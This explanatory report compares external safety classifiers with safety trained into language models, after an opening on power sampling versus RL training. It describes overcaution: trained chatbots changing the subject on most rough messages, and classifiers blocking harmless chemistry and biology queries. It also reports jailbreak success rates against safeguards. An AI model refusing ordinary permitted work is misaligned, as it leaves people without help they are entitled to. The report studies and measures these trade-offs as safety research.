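Once a trained model exists, using it to produce one answer per question on hard mathematics is more accurate than power sampling and takes fewer tokens. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248. For an answer of the base model's average length, their power sampler would generate about 52,000 tokens, 16 times the length of the answer. The HumanEval results for Qwen suggest that power sampling remains useful where no suitable training exists.

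Training also saves computation over power sampling only if the trained model answers enough questions. Chen and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes with eight answers each, or 1.2 million answers. Power sampling adds the equivalent of nearly eight answers to each MATH-500 question, so training would take less generation overall after about 150,000 questions. Their model's accuracy had largely levelled off after five passes, and stopping there would lower the figure to about 38,000. Both estimates leave out the computation that updates the weights.

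With a reliable checker and many sampled answers, the base model is a better choice than ordinary GRPO, because at large k it solves at least as many problems and needs no training. The weighted training of Chen and colleagues matches or beats the base model at every k from 1 to 256, but it requires a training run and has slightly lower single-answer accuracy than GRPO.

Counting tokens instead of attempts favours the base model further, because its answers are shorter. Zhang and colleagues report these results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems.

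| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | 19.8 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

The base model and the trained model solve about the same number of problems when each gets about 256 attempts. But the base model uses half as many tokens per attempt, and 128 of its attempts solved about as many problems as 64 from the trained model. When both token budgets were doubled, the base model led by 4.5 points. With few attempts, the trained model was more efficient. To match a single answer from it, the base model needed a checker and four attempts, which used twice the tokens.

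A decoder that combined both models had the best coverage in this experiment. It took the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, about 4% of the time, and otherwise sampled from the base model. It scored 19.0% at pass@1 and 67.5% at pass@256. At 256 attempts, its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. Running two models at every token takes more computation per attempt, so Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to study what training changes rather than as a practical decoder.

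## Unsafe replies: a classifier on the output versus safety trained into the model

No program can check a reply for harm as reliably as it can check a proof or test code, so developers rely on safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. These classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. Developers can run a classifier on every reply and block what it flags, or train the language model to write safer replies. In a direct comparison from 2020, the separate classifier made a chatbot safer than training did. Later research improved both approaches, and the large developers now use them together. A classifier can add as little as 1% to the computation, so its main drawback is often that it blocks harmless requests.

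### The 2020 chatbot comparison

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues tested both methods on a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. In the first method, a separate classifier checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either one, the program instead suggested a new topic, picked at random from a list of 1,087.

The second method, which the researchers call baked-in safety, used the classifier only to prepare training data. They replaced a reply in the training conversations with a change of subject if the classifier flagged either the reply or the message before it. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on the altered conversations with ordinary likelihood training, and the finished model ran without a classifier.

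The test used 180 conversations in which crowd workers had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Three people judged each system's next reply. In a separate test, people compared ordinary conversations and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The second classifier in the table was also trained on conversations labelled by an earlier classifier.

| System | Safe replies | Preferred to the original |
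|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – |
| First classifier, run separately | 87.2% | 45% |
| First classifier, baked in | 75.6% | 46% |
| Second classifier, run separately | 83.9% | 51% |
| Second classifier, baked in | 78.3% | 49% |
| Classifier trained on provocations, run separately | 94.4% | 47% |

None of the differences in preference was statistically significant, so neither method clearly made the chatbot less engaging. Running the first classifier separately gave 21 more safe replies out of 180 than training it into the model. For the second classifier, the difference was only 10 replies, which could be due to chance. The classifier in the last row, which reached 94.4%, had learned from conversations collected in the same way as the test, and nobody tried training it into the model, so its result can't be fairly compared with those of the trained models.

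The trained models were also overcautious with rough material. Given messages from Reddit, the model fine-tuned with the first classifier changed the subject 66% of the time. Another version, whose pretraining data also included the altered replies, did so 97% of the time, but only 68.3% of its replies to the provocations were safe. In ordinary conversations, the trained models almost never changed the subject.

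How the system responds to a flag also affects how people rate it. People significantly preferred the original chatbot to one trained to give a bland apology instead of suggesting a new topic. They also preferred it to a version that used a classifier to steer away from sensitive subjects such as politics and medical advice.

A ban list was a poor substitute for a classifier. With listed words blocked during beam search, a classifier still flagged between 7.9% and 9.1% of replies to Reddit messages, compared with 10.0% without blocking. The reduction was small because a reply can be offensive without containing any listed word.

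### Filtering the training data or the output

A developer can also use a classifier to remove unsafe text from the data before training. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind study, compared this with filtering the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web pages. The study counted text as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

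The strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first one that its classifier rated very unlikely to be toxic. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
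|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

The output filter did better even though the test favoured the data filter, which had used the same Perspective scores to choose documents. The two filters worked best together.

The data filter also made the model worse at predicting text, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of this was intended, since the loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and 7% on the least toxic. But accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The output filter did not affect the model's abilities but required sampling up to four times per reply.

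Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering they judged most of the texts that still scored high for toxicity to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". Toxicity classifiers often misclassify mentions of minority groups as abuse, so filtering data with them also removes harmless text about those groups.

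The filtered models got worse at predicting all kinds of text. The unfiltered model had predicted text about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for text about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in English associated with white speakers. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African American English and avoided mentioning minority identities.

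An output filter can have the same bias, but an auditor can't detect it from the loss. In the DeepMind study, output filtering raised the loss by a similar, small amount for every group. Filtering affects the loss per token so little that even a filter that rejected every text about actresses could have passed this test. To find such a bias, they have to count the texts the filter blocks for each group.

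### Changing the pretraining objective

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept unsafe text in the training data and changed what the model learned from it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The goals were to avoid toxic text, avoid revealing personal information and follow a style guide for Python code.

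Conditional training, the labelling technique that See and colleagues had used for dialogue, was the best of the five objectives overall. An automatic scorer marked each sentence or line of code "good" or "bad", and the finished model generated text starting from the "good" marker. The average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

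Conditional training kept nearly all of the ordinary model's ability in language tests. Filtering the data also reduced unwanted text, but in the tests on personal information and code style it moved the model further from a strong reference model than any other method did. On programming problems, however, filtering did as well as ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts, and conditional training did worse. The unlikelihood loss, which penalises the tokens of bad sentences, worked well against toxicity but did little to protect personal information.

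Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add the markers later. They took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of ordinary pretraining and used conditional training for the rest. The score for revealing personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth.

They conclude that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the model trained with markers throughout also saw twice as much labelled text as the second model and ten times as much as the third, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback.

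Korbak and colleagues also didn't include a classifier on the output, so they compared ways of training with each other, not with filtering. The same scorers labelled the training data and measured the results, which may make the training look better than it was. They left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because their attempts at it didn't match supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison provides little evidence about the preference tuning that developers now use. Even the best models produced more unwanted text as an automated search found harder prompts, with no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

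### Why most blocked replies can be harmless

When harmful replies are rare, most of the replies that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million replies are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful replies and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked replies are harmful.

Suppose that better training reduces the number of harmful replies from 100 to 10 per million. If the classifier still catches 95% of them, one harmful reply gets through in every two million. But the classifier still blocks about 5,000 harmless replies per million, because training has hardly changed the number of harmless replies. To reduce wrongful blocks, the developer needs a classifier with a lower false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.05%, it would block about 500 harmless replies per million.

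The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because the harmful replies that remain after training may be harder for the classifier to recognise. The calculation also helps explain why raters in the DeepMind study found so many false alarms after detoxification. As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of what the classifier flags is harmless.

Harmful replies may be more common than in this example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies, or 560 in a million, would be flagged as potentially breaking the company's harassment policy. This rate is for the trained model alone, and OpenAI expects its other safeguards to reduce violations in actual use. The estimate comes from automatic labels, and the company calls the method experimental.

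An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. A chemist could therefore find the system almost unusable while most other users never notice the classifiers. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection.

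### How classifiers became cheaper

A classifier that only blocks replies doesn't need extra generations, unlike a filter that redraws, but the developer still has to run it on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two versions. The first reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain prohibited information from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

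The 86% figure is for a model that already had safety training, so the classifier added a large benefit beyond that training. The test used prompts designed to defeat the training, so the figure doesn't mean that training usually fails.

The second version evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it. This cut the number of successful attempts by more than half, but running the full classifier on every exchange would have increased computation by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a first check that uses less computation, a small probe that uses the internal activations the language model already computes. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to the stronger classifier.

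If the stronger classifier adds 50% to the compute for an exchange but runs only on the 2% of exchanges that the probe flags, the average increase is 1%, plus the small amount of compute the probe uses. More false alarms are also acceptable from the probe, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic reports that the complete system adds about 1% to compute. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the same system, reports that it uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on every exchange.

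OpenAI saves computation in a similar way. Its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier the company has that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. This reasoning takes considerable time and computation, so smaller classifiers first select the texts to assess. OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoning classifier alongside the conversation so that users don't have to wait for its result.

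### Blocking too much at first

A developer may choose a broad filter for a more capable model even after achieving a low average refusal rate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, which made false alarms less harmful because users still got an answer. The safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% because it counts whole sessions and includes correctly flagged requests.

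The classifier initially blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules for what counts as harmless or dangerous biology, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related transfers to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers benefited less than people with everyday health questions.

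Updates can also make a filter stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging.

### Training a safer answer instead of a refusal

A model trained to refuse can make the same kind of mistake as a classifier. Traditional refusal training teaches the model to either answer a request fully or decline it, depending on whether the request seems harmful. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, because the user's purpose is often unclear from the request.

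*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. The model first learns from examples to reason about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones. The reward also covers indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative, so the model can give general information and leave out dangerous details. A filter that only passes or blocks replies can provide such an answer only if the model has already written it.

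The study found that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer on dual-use requests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was also more helpful, and its failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways, but controlled experiments also favoured the new training. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, so making a model safer doesn't always make it refuse more harmless requests.

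Trained safety doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. On difficult conversations drawn from real use, the share of acceptable replies about harassment rose from 79.0% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for GPT-5.5, while the share for extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%. OpenAI considers the two models about equal overall and says that most of the declines weren't statistically significant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar mixture. Without the extra filters, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its replies, as OpenAI's added sentence served as a stopgap against goblins.

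### Why developers use both layers

Safety training reduces the number of harmful replies that reach the output classifier, which catches some of those that remain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data.

A separate classifier is easier to change than the model itself. A developer can adjust the classifier's threshold or add a rule within days, although a thorough revision can take weeks, as it did for Fable 5. Changing the model's behaviour requires another training run and new tests of its other abilities. A classifier that reads a written policy is even easier to change, because the developer can edit the policy without retraining anything. However, OpenAI notes that a classifier trained for a particular risk may be more accurate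 when the risk is complex.

Separate layers are also easier to audit. Testers can measure how many harmful texts a classifier catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, without changing the language model. They can also test the language model with the classifier switched off, as OpenAI did for its harassment estimate. If testers measured only the complete system, they could miss a decline in the model's own safety because a good classifier was still catching the harmful replies.

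A filter also lets a developer give different users different levels of access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone but gives only approved people and organisations direct access to Mythos. With training alone, Anthropic would have needed two sets of weights or a model that could reliably judge who was entitled to an answer.

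Filters can't provide complete protection, however good they become. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows limits, under standard cryptographic assumptions, on what a filter weaker than the model can guarantee.

Training matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't ensure that everyone who runs the model will also run the classifier. Xu and colleagues gave this as a reason to build safety into the model, even though their separate classifier worked better. For models with published weights, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes removing dangerous material from the pretraining data, which is harder to undo by tampering with the model later.
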